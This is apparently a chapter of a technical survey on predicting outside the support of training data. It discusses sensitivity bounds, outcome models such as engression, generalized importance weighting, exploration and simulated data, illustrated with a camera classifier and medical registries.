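### Varying L until the conclusion changes

Khan and colleagues advise against committing to one value of L in advance. An analyst can instead find the largest L at which the conclusion behind a decision still holds, then judge whether the outcome could change faster than that. In the Yahoo test, someone might want to adopt the rule with a cutoff of 0.3 only if its click rate were at least 4.5%. The lower limit stays above 4.5% as long as L is no more than 0.5. This is a fairly mild assumption, because it allows a difference of 0.1 in one characteristic to change a visitor's click rate by 5 percentage points, which is more than the whole required rate.

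*A Sensitivity Approach to Causal Inference Under Limited Overlap* applies the same reasoning to trimmed studies. It bounds the worst-case trimming bias to find how irregular the outcome would have to be to overturn the main finding. In the stroke registry, for example, the trimmed effect was 13.3 points, and recovery with the drug fell by 30 points from the first arrival group to the second. If recovery with the drug changes by at most 30 points from the second group to the third, between 10% and 70% of late arrivals would recover with it. The effect on all 1,000 patients would then be between 10 and 16 points, so the trimmed figure would be off by at most 3.3 points.

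This procedure can show that the data don't support a conclusion. Suppose someone claims that the drug would not harm late arrivals, 30% of whom recover without it. That holds only if recovery with the drug falls by at most 10 points between the second group and the third. It fell by 30 points between the first two, so the claim assumes a more gradual change than the registry shows.

The answer for the camera is less clear. Suppose its operator will accept an error rate of up to 20%. The upper limit is 0.155 + 0.4 × L, so the classifier passes if L is at most 0.1125, which is one and a half times the slope between day and dusk. Someone who knows the camera would have to judge whether the error rate could rise that fast after dark. The answer also depends on the scale. With night at 4, the classifier passes only if L is at most 0.056, and the slope between day and dusk in the archive is already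 steeper than that.

Intervals may still usually contain the truth when L is set somewhat too low. In simulations by Koo and colleagues, where the right L was known, 95% intervals contained the truth 97% of the time with half that value and 93% of the time with a quarter of it. One likely reason is that the bounds allow every uncovered outcome to change in the same direction as fast as L permits, which real outcomes seldom do. In the same study, the standard method's intervals contained the truth as little as 60% of the time, and larger samples did not reliably help. But these simulations used smooth outcomes, so they do not show what happens if a classifier fails abruptly once the light drops below some level. Only conclusions supported by the worst-case bounds, such as the drug's benefit over no treatment across the whole registry, hold for every L and every way of measuring distance.

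## Extrapolating with a model of the outcome

A range may be too wide to act on. In the camera example, the operator's decision depended on a value of L that nobody could check. The alternative is to fit a model to the covered cases, use it to predict the uncovered ones, and report a single number. Predicting for inputs outside the support of the data is called extrapolation.

### The case for a model

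Scientists often predict beyond their data. Pfister and Bühlmann (2024), in *Extrapolation-Aware Nonparametric Statistical Inference*, give the example of measuring gravity in a laboratory and using the result to calculate the energy needed to launch a rocket. No laboratory experiment resembles a launch, but the same physical law governs both. They contrast this with predicting a drug's effect on infants from a trial in adults, where nobody fully understands the mechanism.

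The impossibility theorems do not rule out such predictions, because they apply only when nothing connects the outcomes inside the covered region to those outside it. A physical law is such a connection. A physicist who knows that a dropped object falls ½gt² metres in t seconds without air resistance can measure g in a two-second fall and predict the distance of a ten-second one, because g is the only unknown in the formula. If the formula is right, refusing to answer or reporting a wide range would be needlessly cautious.

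Pfister and Bühlmann sort the assumptions behind extrapolation into three groups. A parametric assumption fixes a formula with a few unknown numbers. A functional constraint assumes that some property of the outcome, such as always rising, still holds outside the training data. A mechanistic assumption describes how the inputs produce the outcome.

### Where the weights stop correcting the model

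A doubly robust estimator might seem to protect against a bad outcome model. It adds two terms:

average of μ̂(x) over deployment inputs + average of w(x) · (loss − μ̂(x)) over training examples

Here μ̂(x) is the model's predicted loss at x, and the second term corrects its mistakes. Suppose the model predicts that the roadside classifier's error rates are 10% by day, 10% at dusk and 30% at night. The first term is 0.3 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.18. The measured rates are 5% by day and 20% at dusk, so the second term is 0.8 × 0.375 × (−0.05) + 0.2 × 1.5 × 0.10 = 0.015. The total is 0.195, which is the sum of 0.075 from the measured day and dusk rates and 0.4 × 0.3 from the predicted night rate.

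The weights correct the wrong predictions for day and dusk, but the night prediction enters the total uncorrected. If the true error rate at night is e, the estimate is off by 0.4 × (0.3 − e), no matter how large the archive is.

### A line and a curve

Suppose the engineers also test the classifier at three light levels between day and dusk, so they have 1,000 labelled images at each of five levels. They fit a straight line and a curve that doubles with every unit of darkness d.

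| Darkness d | Measured error rate | Line: 4.4 + 7.4d | Curve: 5.2 × 2ᵈ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (day) | 5% | 4.4% | 5.2% |
| 0.5 | 8% | 8.1% | 7.4% |
| 1 | 11% | 11.8% | 10.4% |
| 1.5 | 15% | 15.5% | 14.7% |
| 2 (dusk) | 20% | 19.2% | 20.8% |
| 3 (night) | no data | 26.6% | 41.6% |
| 4 (foggy night) | no data | 34.0% | 83.2% |

Both models fit every measured rate to within 0.8 points, which is within the sampling error. But the line predicts a deployment risk of 18.1% and the curve predicts 24.1%. Under the earlier 20% limit, the operator would keep the classifier if she trusted the line and reject it if she trusted the curve. With enough additional images taken between day and dusk, she could tell which model fits better. She still wouldn't know the rate at night, because many other curves match the better model up to dusk and diverge from it afterward.

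King and Zeng (2006), in *The Dangers of Extreme Counterfactuals*, call this problem model dependence. They define it as the distance between the predictions of two models that fit about equally well where data are plentiful. Let g₁ and g₂ be the models, x* a point in the middle of the data, and x the point of interest. By the triangle inequality,

|g₁(x) − g₂(x)| ≤ |g₁(x) − g₁(x*)| + |g₂(x) − g₂(x*)| + |g₁(x*) − g₂(x*)|

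The last term is close to zero because the models agree in the middle of the data. If the models change by at most L₁ and L₂ per unit of distance, the first two terms are at most L₁ and L₂ times the distance from x to x*. The disagreement is then at most about (L₁ + L₂) times that distance. Two models can still agree far from the data, but their possible disagreement grows the farther x is from x*.

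Confidence intervals don't solve the problem. The interval around the line gets wider towards night, but its calculation assumes that the true relation is a line. King and Zeng plot an example in which a quadratic model fits the data as well as a line does, but soon leaves the line's interval.

Their practical check uses only the inputs to test whether a case lies inside the convex hull, the smallest convex shape that contains all the data. They applied it to a data set on state failure, asking what would happen if every autocracy became a full democracy and the reverse. Of the 5,814 hypothetical cases, each a country in a given year, 71.6% lay outside the hull. Canada as an autocracy in 1996 was outside, because no autocracy in the data was otherwise similar to Canada. Poland as an autocracy in 1990 was inside. The hull can contain gaps, so a case inside it may still be far from any data.

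King and Zeng conclude that looking for a better model is futile without better data, a better theory or a different question. Several recent papers work out how much theory is enough to extrapolate.

### Features that never occurred together

Suppose another camera's archive has no wet nights, and its error rates are 5% on dry days, 9% on wet days and 20% on dry nights. If the effects of light and weather on the error rate are additive, rain adds 4 points at night as it does by day, so the rate on wet nights is 24%. Wet nights have no importance weight, but the additive assumption identifies their error rate exactly. If rain instead multiplied the error rate by 1.8, as it does by day, the rate on wet nights would be 36%.

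*First Steps Toward Understanding the Extrapolation of Nonlinear Models to Unseen Domains* (Dong and Ma, 2023) studies a general version of this. The models have the form f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + …, where each part can be any function of its own feature or group of features. The distribution of each feature may change only moderately between training and deployment, but the combinations of features may change far more. Dong and Ma prove that such models extrapolate to unseen distributions if the covariance of the features is well-conditioned, which roughly means that no feature is almost determined by the others. An archive of only dry days and wet nights would fail this condition, because rain and darkness always occur together in it and their effects can't be separated.

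Dong and Ma describe their assumptions as stylized. The assumptions also don't help with the original roadside camera, whose archive has no night images in any weather. Additivity can fill in missing combinations of values seen in training, but it provides no information about a new value.

*Statistical Learning under Heterogeneous Distribution Shift* (2023) applies a similar idea where overlap holds but the weights are large. The usual bound on deployment error multiplies the training error by a measure of the shift in the joint distribution of the features. When the prediction is a sum of two parts, one from a simpler class of functions, the error can depend much less on the joint shift and more on the shift in the feature used by the other part alone.

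Additivity can also hold among hidden variables. *Extrapolation Guarantees for Perturbation Modeling Under the Additive Latent Shift Assumption* (2025) considers experiments in which each intervention shifts some hidden variables by an amount linear in its strength. Its main theorem shows that the effects of new interventions can be predicted if they are linear combinations of ones already tried. Without linearity, researchers can still work out how the tried interventions shifted the hidden variables relative to each other, but they cannot predict what a new one would do, because nothing links it to the old ones.

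### Information in the noise

Most regression models add noise after the function, so that Y = g(X) + η. *Engression* (Shen and Meinshausen, 2023) instead adds it to the input, so that Y = g(X + η), with an optional term βX. Suppose the training inputs go up to 10 and the noise lies between −2 and 2. If g is increasing, the highest outcomes at X = 10 are close to g(12), so the data contain information about g beyond 10. If the noise came after the function, the highest outcomes at 10 would be close to g(10) + 2 and would give no information about g(12).

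Ordinary regression misses this information because it fits only the average outcome at each input. Engression trains a neural network to reproduce the whole distribution of outcomes. Shen and Meinshausen prove two main results for a single input variable when g is strictly monotone and twice differentiable:

- If the noise can be arbitrarily large, the distribution of outcomes at covered inputs determines the distribution at all inputs. If the noise comes after the function, two models can agree on every covered input and differ without limit elsewhere.
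- If the noise is symmetric and never exceeds η_max, the training inputs cover everything up to x_max, and the true function is nonlinear and among the candidates, engression with unlimited data recovers g up to x_max + η_max.

In the example, engression recovers g and predicts the median outcome correctly up to 12. If the noise is spread evenly between −2 and 2, it predicts the 90th percentile correctly only up to 10.4, because high percentiles depend on values of g further out. Noisier data allow extrapolation over a longer distance, the opposite of what one would normally expect.

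Shen and Meinshausen also work out a case where the assumption is wrong. The true function is quadratic, the noise is added after the function is applied, and the training data contain only two input values. Engression then converges to a straight line through the average outcomes at those two values. The line is better behaved than an arbitrary curve, but it is still wrong wherever the quadratic departs from it.

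### Limits taken from the covered data

The Lipschitz bounds described earlier require the analyst to choose L, whereas Pfister and Bühlmann take the limits on the slope from the data. They assume that the outcome's slope in each direction outside the covered region stays within the range of slopes found inside it. The analyst can make the same assumption about the second derivative, which measures how fast the slope changes, or about a higher derivative.

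They prove that any function that matches the covered data and obeys these limits lies between two bounds, and that such functions can come as close to either bound as one likes. The bounds meet inside the covered region and separate outside it, so the analyst doesn't need to know where the region ends.

A third model of the camera data shows how much the extrapolated rate depends on which derivative we assume stays within its earlier range. The quadratic 5 + 5d + 1.25d² fits the five measured rates to within about 0.3 points. Its slope rises from 5 at d = 0 to 10 at dusk, where the error rate is 20%. If the slope stays between 5 and 10, the error rate at night is between 25% and 30%. If instead the second derivative stays at 2.5, its value up to dusk, the rate at night is 31.25%, which is above that range. The first assumption doesn't let the slope rise past 10, while the second requires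 it to, and we cannot tell from the measured rates which is right.

### Anaesthesia without surgery

In 2016, the US Food and Drug Administration warned that long or repeated anaesthesia late in pregnancy might harm the child's developing brain. A simple comparison can't separate the effects of anaesthesia and surgery in pregnancy, because mothers who have one always have the other. In *Addressing an extreme positivity violation*, Pitts, Guo and colleagues (2025) used knowledge of the mechanism to separate them.

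The study used records from Medicaid, the US public insurance programme for people on low incomes. It compared 31,494 children whose mothers had an appendix or gallbladder removed during pregnancy with 14.3 million whose mothers did not. The outcome was a diagnosis of a behavioural disorder such as ADHD, depression or anxiety. The researchers wanted to know the risk for children exposed to anaesthesia without surgery, but no such children exist.

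Two assumptions make this possible. Surgery affects the child's risk only through recorded events such as infection, a long hospital stay or premature birth, and anaesthesia does not affect those events. The calculation then has two steps:

1. Among exposed children, estimate the risk of a diagnosis for each combination of events and background characteristics.
2. Average those risks using the frequency of the events among similar mothers who had no surgery.

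In an invented example, premature birth is the only event, and it happens in 30% of pregnancies with surgery and 10% of those without. Children exposed to anaesthesia have a 20% risk of a diagnosis if premature and 12% if not. With surgery, their overall risk is 0.3 × 20% + 0.7 × 12% = 14.4%. With anaesthesia but no surgery, it would be 0.1 × 20% + 0.9 × 12% = 12.8%. If unexposed children have a risk of 10.8%, anaesthesia multiplies the risk by 1.19 and surgery multiplies it by a further 1.13.

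The second step uses importance weighting again, with a weight of 0.1 / 0.3 for premature exposed children and 0.9 / 0.7 for the other exposed children. This is possible because the assumptions shift the problem to premature birth, where exposed and unexposed mothers overlap, even though no mother has anaesthesia without surgery. The same approach cannot identify the effect of surgery without anaesthesia. Some complications, such as an infected wound, happen only after surgery, so the unexposed children provide no data on the risk from these complications.

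Anaesthesia and surgery together raised the risk of a diagnosis by age 10 by an estimated 16%. Anaesthesia alone accounted for a 13% increase (95% interval 10% to 16%) and surgery for a 2% increase. The intervals are narrow because the data set is huge, but they don't account for errors in the assumptions. If surgery also raised the risk by 13% through some unrecorded route, the estimated effect of anaesthesia would disappear. Pitts and colleagues name inflammation after the operation and the use of the painkiller acetaminophen as possible routes. The illness that required the operation may also affect the child, and they could not adjust for it because every exposed mother was ill. They say they have moved closer to the effect of interest but have not fully solved the problem.

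They also describe how to use the idea when only some patients lack overlap. In the stroke registry, suppose a scan before treatment shows how much brain tissue doctors can still save, and that arrival time affects recovery only through this amount. Among treated patients in both the early and middle groups, 76% recover if the amount is large and 28% if it is small. If one in eight late arrivals has a large amount, 34% of them would recover with the drug. The effect on all 1,000 patients is then 12.4 points instead of a range from 9 to 19.

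### What neural networks compute far from their data

Models differ in what they predict outside their training data. Shen and Meinshausen fit several models to points from a cubic curve. The linear model continued in a straight line. Random forests, which average many decision trees, predicted a constant beyond the edge of the data. A neural network fit the data almost perfectly but made arbitrary predictions outside it.

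A network's formula limits what it can predict far from the training data. Many networks consist of rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output zero when their input is negative and pass it on unchanged when it is positive. Along a straight path away from the data, the input to each first-layer unit changes at a constant rate, so the unit can switch on or off at most once. After the last switch, the first layer's outputs all change at constant rates, and the same argument applies to each later layer. Far enough along the path, the network's output is therefore exactly a straight line, whatever the true function does.

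The training data do not fully determine the slope of that line. A unit that is off for every training input has no effect on the training loss, so gradient descent never adjusts it. If the unit turns on for an input outside the training data, it adds a slope that depends on its random starting weights. Two networks trained on the same data can therefore extrapolate with different slopes.

Shen and Meinshausen saw such scatter in air quality data when they predicted nitrogen oxides from hydrocarbon levels, training only on the lowest quarter of the hydrocarbon readings. They used networks of three to nine layers, each with ten random starts. Ordinary regression and engression did about equally well inside the training range. Beyond it, the regression networks' predictions spread over the whole plot, more widely for deeper networks. Engression stayed accurate for some distance and then drifted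 moderately. Since both methods used the same architectures, engression's advantage came from its assumption about noise. Dong and Ma note that even two-layer networks have no guarantee outside the training support without further assumptions about the shift.

Disagreement among networks can indicate that an input lies outside the training data. Agreement is less informative, because models can share a tendency unrelated to the truth, as random forests do when their predictions all level off outside the data.

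Classifiers become overconfident when their scores keep growing in a straight line outside the training data. A two-label classifier gives one label a probability of 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ), where s is that label's score minus the other's. If s grows by 1 with each unit of distance, then ten units past the point where the labels were equally likely, the classifier gives that label a probability above 99.99%, even though it had no training data there.

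Night images are a different case because darkness makes pixel values smaller, not larger. As different scenes get darker, their images all approach the same black image, and the network's outputs approach the same constant. If that constant means "no pedestrian" and 10% of night images contain one, the error rate is 10%. This is lower than the classifier's 20% at dusk, even though the classifier now misses every pedestrian. If the constant means "pedestrian", the error rate is 90%. Neither figure is close to what the line or the curve predicts for night.

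### Which assumptions the covered data can test

The objection to the choice of L applies to extrapolation too, because nobody can test the assumption outside the covered region. But some assumptions also imply something about the covered region, and data there can show that they are false.

| Assumption | What could refute it in the covered data | What stays untested |
|---|---|---|
| The error rate follows a line | Measured rates that bend | Whether the line continues |
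| Light and weather add up | Rain adding more errors at dusk than by day | The effect of rain at night |
| Noise enters before the function | A spread of outcomes that doesn't fit the slope of g | Whether the noise behaves the same way at new inputs |
| Slopes stay within the observed limits | Nothing, because the limits come from these data | The slope outside |
| Arrival time matters only through the scan | Different recovery rates for early and middle arrivals with the same scan | Whether this holds after 24 hours |
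| Surgery matters only through recorded events | Nothing, because no mother had one exposure alone | Any other route |

An analyst can also test a method by hiding part of the covered data. Suppose the engineers use only the three brightest levels, with error rates of 5%, 8% and 11%, to predict the rate at dusk. A line gives 17% and a fitted exponential curve gives about 24%, but the measured rate is 20%. The slope limits also miss it, because the slope is 6 between each pair of bright levels, which again predicts 17%.

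If a method fails to extrapolate from overcast days to dusk, we have no reason to trust it at night. Success is weaker evidence, because the change from dusk to night may be of a different kind. For example, if the camera switches to infrared after dark, tests on day and dusk images can't show how well the classifier will work at night.

How much weight to give these checks depends on how well the researcher knows the formula. *Empirical versus Theoretical Claims about Extreme Counterfactuals*, a reply to critics of King and Zeng, recommends the pair's data-based measures when researchers are unsure of the functional form or of whether it applies to the new case, and says that this is the usual situation. The physicist with the falling object is an exception because other experiments have tested the law far outside her two seconds of data, while the camera's engineers have only their five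 light levels.

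## Collecting data from the uncovered region

The camera's engineers can estimate the error rate at night by labeling a few hundred of the night images the camera takes every day. The last two sections used ranges and models in place of those labels because the training distribution does not determine the label probabilities at inputs it cannot produce, as *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) also notes. With labels from the uncovered region, the remaining error is sampling error, which shrinks as the engineers label more images. Enlarging the archive, by contrast, does not correct a wrong value of L or a wrong formula.

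### One hundred night images

Suppose the engineers label 100 night images chosen at random, and the classifier gets 25 wrong. The deployment risk is 0.075 + 0.4e, where e is the error rate at night, so the estimate is 0.075 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.175.

Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of error. If n independent results all lie between 0 and 1, the probability that their average misses the true average by t or more is at most 2·exp(−2nt²). For 95% confidence, set this to 0.05 and solve for t:

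t = √(ln 40 / (2n))

With n = 100, t = √(3.69 / 200) = 0.136. Night images are 40% of deployment, so the margin for the total risk is 0.4 × 0.136 = 0.054, and the risk lies between 0.121 and 0.229. Without the labels, it could be anywhere from 0.075 to 0.475. The calculation treats the 0.075 and the 40% as exact, which is reasonable if the archive and the stock of unlabelled images are both large. The margin is cautious because Hoeffding's inequality holds for any error rate and any sample size; the usual bell-curve formula gives 0.034.

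The labels can also be used to test the models from the last section. They give a range of 11.4% to 38.6% for the night-time error rate, which rules out the exponential curve's prediction (41.6%) but not the straight line's (26.6%).

The operator who accepts an error rate of up to 20% still can't decide, because 0.229 is too high. To get a margin of m, she needs

n = ln 40 × (1 − α)² / (2m²)

labels, where α is the covered share. If the classifier goes on getting a quarter of the night images wrong, a margin of 0.025 is enough, and that takes 473 labels. The number depends on the square of the uncovered share, so 30 labels would do if only 10% of the images came from night.

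If the engineers ignored the archive and labelled random deployment images of all kinds, they would need 625 labels instead of 100 for the same margin of 0.054. Old and new labels do not always complement each other like this. According to *Help Me Help You* (2024), in some problems the best achievable accuracy depends on only one of the two data sets.

### Generalized importance weighting

The same labels can also help train a better classifier. *Accelerated Dynamic Importance Weighting with Versatile Divergence-Minimizing Estimators* (2026) notes that importance-weighting methods typically already rely on a small labelled sample from deployment. But they use it only to set the weights on the training examples, as in the four-squares experiment.

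Fang and colleagues proposed a method, generalized importance weighting, that also trains on the uncovered part of this sample. It works as follows:

1. Train a neural network briefly on the training data (ten passes in most of their experiments) and use one of its hidden layers to turn each image into a list of features.
2. Fit a one-class support vector machine to the features of the training images. This is a detector that learns where a single set of points lies and scores how well a new point fits in.
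3. Score the labelled deployment images. Those with high scores count as covered and the rest as uncovered. The covered fraction is the estimate of α.
4. At each training step, choose weights that make the losses on the training images follow the same distribution as the losses on the covered deployment images.
5. Add the ordinary average loss on the uncovered deployment images, and adjust the network to reduce the total.

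The quantity that the network minimizes is

α · (weighted average loss on training examples) + (1 − α) · (average loss on uncovered deployment examples)

Fang and colleagues prove that this equals the deployment risk for every model in all four cases of how the training and deployment supports relate. If the training support covers the whole deployment support, α is 1 and the method reduces to plain importance weighting. The proof does not assume covariate shift, because the weights depend on labels as well as inputs.

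The weight in this formula must use the density of the *covered part* of deployment. If it used the full deployment density, as plain weighting does, the average would already include the factor α, and multiplying by α again would count the covered share twice. In the camera example, the covered part is half day and half dusk. Using its density gives the rescaled weights from the first section and an average of 0.125, so the formula gives 0.6 × 0.125 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.175. With the full density, it would give 0.6 × 0.075 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.145. Fang and colleagues write the weight with a symbol they defined earlier using the full density, but their algorithm estimates the correct weight because step 4 compares the training images only with covered deployment images.

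They tested the method on three image collections, with gaps that they created by leaving out whole groups of training images:

- Handwritten digits: the odd-or-even task described earlier, with either 0 to 9 or 2 to 9 in deployment.
- Coloured digits: the model names the digit. Training digits are all red, and deployment digits are red, green or blue in equal shares.
- CIFAR-20: the model sorts small photographs into 20 broad categories, each with five subclasses. It trains on two of the five and meets all of them. For aquatic mammals, it sees beavers and dolphins in training but no whales, seals or otters.

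The labelled deployment sample had two images per digit in the digit tests and 1,000 images in the CIFAR-20 test. The figures are average accuracies over five runs.

| Test | Deployment sample alone | Plain weighting | Training data, then the sample | Generalized weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits 0–3, then 0–9 | 78.9% | 80.5% | 88.3% | 95.2% |
| Digits 0–3, then 2–9 | 79.9% | 75.1% | 86.3% | 90.9% |
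| Red, then three colours | 31.2% | 39.5% | 80.4% | 93.9% |
| CIFAR-20 | 28.6% | 55.8% | 42.8% | 59.7% |

Plain weighting reached 39.5% accuracy on the coloured digits. A model that read every red digit correctly and guessed at random among the ten digits for the rest would reach 40%, so the model seems to have learned almost nothing about green and blue digits from weighting. Adding twenty labelled images raised accuracy to 94%.

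The gain on photographs was much smaller. Generalized weighting got 58.0%, within two points of the best of the other weighting methods, and another method, CCSA, got 60.9%. CCSA also uses the labelled deployment sample, and trains the network to place images with the same label close together. Its results fell further than those of generalized weighting when the training data had other faults as well. When one class of digits was 100 times rarer in training than the other, CCSA got 72.7% on the digits 0 to 9 and generalized weighting got 91.5%.

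The method depends on the detector. On the plain digits it correctly sorted the 20 deployment images into 8 covered and 12 uncovered, and the scores formed two separate peaks. This was an easy case because the uncovered digits never appeared in the training data. A camera's images darken gradually from dusk to night, so the scores might not separate as well. To measure the effect of detector mistakes, Fang and colleagues deliberately misclassified some of the sample in a test where 20% of the training labels were wrong. Accuracy fell from 94.6% to 86.8% when they labelled 70% of the uncovered images as covered, which brings the method closer to plain weighting. Labelling covered images as uncovered lowered accuracy by only about one point.

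They admit three limits. The sample must come from exactly the deployment distribution, and it can't be very small. The uncovered images are also used both to train the model and to check it, so the check may be too optimistic about the uncovered region. To estimate the retrained classifier's risk, an operator therefore needs a second set of labeled night images that were not used for training.

### Exploring on purpose

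A recommender can collect the missing data only by showing users the products that its logging policy never chose. Engineers arrange this by adding randomness to the policy. The simplest method, epsilon-greedy, picks an action uniformly at random with a fixed probability ε and the usual action otherwise. Each of the K actions then has a probability of at least ε/K, so there are no structural violations of overlap.

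Practical violations can remain even when some decisions are random. *JUBILEE* (2026), a benchmark that simulates debt collection, combines four ways of contacting a borrower with eleven discount ranges, which makes 44 possible offers. If one decision in ten is random, the minimum probability of each offer is only 0.23%, and a single record can have a weight of up to 440.

Exploration also reduces performance each time a random action is worse than the usual one. If the usual choice earns a click from 5% of visitors and a random one from 3%, exploring on a tenth of visits loses 4% of the clicks. Some companies accept larger losses for a short time. The Japanese fashion retailer ZOZOTOWN showed items chosen uniformly at random to 1.37 million visitors over seven days, according to *A Privacy Budgeting Framework for Online Experimentation* (2026). Click rates for the 80 items ranged from 0.12%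 to 0.78%, so the retailer showed its least-clicked item as often as one that attracted more than six times as many clicks. *Unbiased Offline Evaluation of Contextual-bandit-based News Article Recommendation Algorithms* (2010), which relies on similar random logs from Yahoo, notes that concerns about user satisfaction may rule out collecting them elsewhere.

Choosing the random actions well can reduce the number of records needed. *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* (Douglas, Persson and Provost, 2026) simulates a new rule that picks from the ten best of 10,000 items. If the logging rule picks uniformly from all 10,000, only about one record in 1,000 concerns an item that the new rule would choose. A log of 1,000 records has no such record 37% of the time, and the estimate is then zero. A log that showed only the ten items with the highest estimated rewards was as accurate with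 1,000 records as the uniform log with 100,000. But it gave the other 9,990 items no chance of being shown, so it can't be used to evaluate a rule that prefers any of them. Douglas and colleagues prove that the uniform log has the smallest worst-case error when the designer knows neither the rewards nor the rule to evaluate.

If the designer knows the new rule's probabilities and each item's reward rate, the best logging rule shows each item in proportion to its probability under the new rule times the square root of its reward rate. Suppose the new rule splits evenly between two items with click rates of 4% and 1%. The best logging rule then shows the first item two-thirds of the time and gets clicks from 3% of visitors, compared with 2.5% under the new rule. In this case, exploring loses no clicks relative to running the new rule, and it also gives a more precise estimate.

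*Making Contextual Decisions with Low Technical Debt* (Agarwal, Bird and colleagues, 2016) describes a Microsoft system that chose articles for the MSN home page, which served tens of millions of users. In the most prominent slot, the system chose at random 33% of the time and recorded the probability of each choice. In a live comparison with the editors' own ordering, it got over 25% more clicks on one segment of the page over two weeks, and 5.3% more on another segment with ten times the traffic. These figures should include the clicks lost to random choices. The random choices were rarely terrible because editors had selected the articles. Nobody ran the same system without exploration, so the figures do not show how much exploration contributed to the gain.

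The recorded probabilities have to be right. MSN's editors sometimes locked an article in place, overriding the system. When Agarwal and colleagues simulated such overrides in 10% of the training records without correcting the probabilities, the learned rule's estimated performance was three times its performance on test data.

Exploration also works for predictions about people. In the summer of 2020, Greece could test only about 17% of arriving households for COVID-19. Bastani, Drakopoulos and colleagues describe Eva, the system that chose whom to test, in *Efficient and Targeted COVID-19 Border Testing via Reinforcement Learning*. Eva sent most tests to types of traveller with high estimated infection rates, but reserved some for types whose rates were uncertain. The designers argue that without these reserved tests, Eva would soon have had no recent results for many types and would have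 missed a sudden rise among them. They estimate that during the peak season Eva found 1.85 times as many infected travellers as random testing would have. This estimate again covers the whole system, not the exploratory tests alone.

They also trained models to identify high-risk countries from public statistics such as cases and deaths per head. On a scale where 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect, the models scored between 0.50 and 0.52, or 0.62 when they were also given each country's identity. The benchmark was Eva's own noisy estimates, but data on the general population were clearly a poor substitute for labels from testing travellers.

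### Simulated data

A simulator can generate and label inputs that are missing from the training data. *Developing AI Agents with Simulated Data* (2026) cites researchers who used a driving simulator to generate automatically labeled images of rare street objects such as fire hydrants. *Synthetic Examples Improve Generalization for Rare Classes* (2019) adds simulated images of rare animals to photographs from automatic wildlife cameras.

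For the roadside classifier, adding simulated night images would make the weights well defined again, because the combined data would cover all of deployment. This assumes that the classifier does as well on simulated nights as on real ones. If its error rate on simulated nights is e′, the estimated risk is 0.075 + 0.4e′, which is off by 0.4 × (e′ − e). The outcome model in the last section made the same error, so a simulator is best understood as a very detailed outcome model. Engineers call the difference between simulated and real data the sim-to-real gap. *Should I Use This Synthetic Dataset for Training?* (2026) points out that real data is needed to tell whether training on a simulator's output will help.

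The real data may come from other tasks, and *Valid Inference with Synthetic Data via Task Exchangeability* (2026) uses past tasks for which researchers have both real and synthetic results. Suppose the engineers simulated nights for 19 other cameras that do have night labels, and the simulated error rate was always within 6 percentage points of the real one. If the new camera is exchangeable with the others, so that any of the 20 was equally likely to have the largest gap, there is at most a 5% chance that its own gap exceeds 6 points. With a simulated error rate of 28%, a gap of at most 6 points would put the total risk between 0.163 and 0.211. The engineers must now assume that the cameras are exchangeable instead of assuming that the simulator is accurate, and they may find that easier to judge.

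A simulator can help without introducing bias if the engineers have even a few night labels. *Uncertainty Quantification and Data Efficiency in AI* (2025) covers *prediction-powered inference*, which starts from a model's predictions and corrects them with real labels. The engineers could train a second model on simulated nights to predict which real night images the classifier gets wrong. They would average its predictions over thousands of unlabelled night images, then add the average of truth minus prediction on the labelled ones. The doubly robust estimator uses the same correction term, and it failed at night only because the archive had no night labels. If the predictions are right nine times in ten and the true error rate is 25%, about 53 labels give the same precision as 100 labels without the predictions. Bad predictions would waste effort, but the correction would still remove their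 bias.

### Cost, and gaps that nobody knows about

Labels from deployment are expensive. *On the Value of Target Data in Transfer Learning* (2020) treats this as a budgeting problem, in which training and deployment labels have different prices and cheap unlabelled data help to decide how many of each to buy. According to *Marginal Singularity, and the Benefits of Labels in Covariate-Shift* (2018), transfer is hardest when the training data poorly cover the regions where deployment inputs are concentrated. In the camera example, a night label could cost a hundred times as much as a day label and still be the better purchase, because no number of day labels reduces the uncertainty about night.

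The engineers may not need individual labels. *Importance Weighting for Unlabeled-unlabeled Learning under Distribution Shift* (2026) trains classifiers on pairs of unlabelled batches that contain different proportions of the two classes. Given a small pair from deployment and a larger pair from the training data, its method tended to outperform classifiers trained on either pair alone.

Cost is a stronger objection when failures are rare but severe. About 500 labels are enough to tell whether an error rate is below 20%, but the operator needs about 30,000 labelled inputs without a single failure to show with 95% confidence that failures occur in fewer than 1 in 10,000 inputs. Training first on a much broader data set might leave fewer gaps to fill, but someone would still have to check whether it did. Some labels are too dangerous or unethical to collect.

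A random sample of deployment inputs answers much of the other objection, that engineers can only collect what they know to be missing. Engineers may notice that the archive has no night images but not think of snow on the lens. A random sample includes such unforeseen inputs in proportion to how often they occur. If snow affects 1% of images, a random sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one. The sample will probably miss a much rarer type of input, but that type also adds little to the average error rate, since a 0.1% share adds at most 0.001. The average is a poor guide if those few images matter far more than the rest.

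Most inputs in a random sample are ones the archive already covers, so engineers may prefer to label a small random sample first and then collect more from any gaps it reveals. They also have to repeat this as deployment changes. Eva discarded test results more than 16 days old because infection rates changed too quickly for older results to be useful, and a camera may need new labels whenever someone replaces the street lights.

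## Whether overlap should be judged on raw inputs or on learned features

The camera example sorted images into day, dusk and night, but a real archive contains only pixels, and probably no two of its images are identical. An engineer who compares images pixel by pixel will find that every deployment image is new, while one who compares only their average brightness may find that most of them resemble archived images. The covered share α, which the bounds and the combined estimators need, therefore depends on how the engineer describes an input.

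### Small shifts add up

Many studies assume *strict overlap*, which means every patient's propensity score lies between some η and 1 − η. In *Overlap in Observational Studies with High-Dimensional Covariates*, D'Amour, Ding and colleagues show that this condition on individual patients also limits how much the treated and untreated groups can differ as a whole.

If two groups are of equal size and η = 0.1, the weight w that turns one group into the other lies between 1/9 and 9 and averages 1. Its variance is therefore at most (1 − 1/9)(9 − 1) = 7.1, and its standard deviation at most 2.67. For any number g computed from the covariates, the difference between the two groups' averages of g equals the average of (g − mean of g)(w − 1) in the first group. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this is at most the standard deviation of g times that of w, so the averages of g can differ by at most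 2.67 standard deviations.

This bound applies to p independent covariates, each with a standard deviation of 1, if g is the position along the line that joins the two groups' means. The standard deviation of g is also 1, so the means are at most 2.67 apart in total. The average difference per covariate is therefore at most 2.67 / √p, which is 0.84 with 10 covariates, 0.27 with 100 and 0.08 with 1,000.

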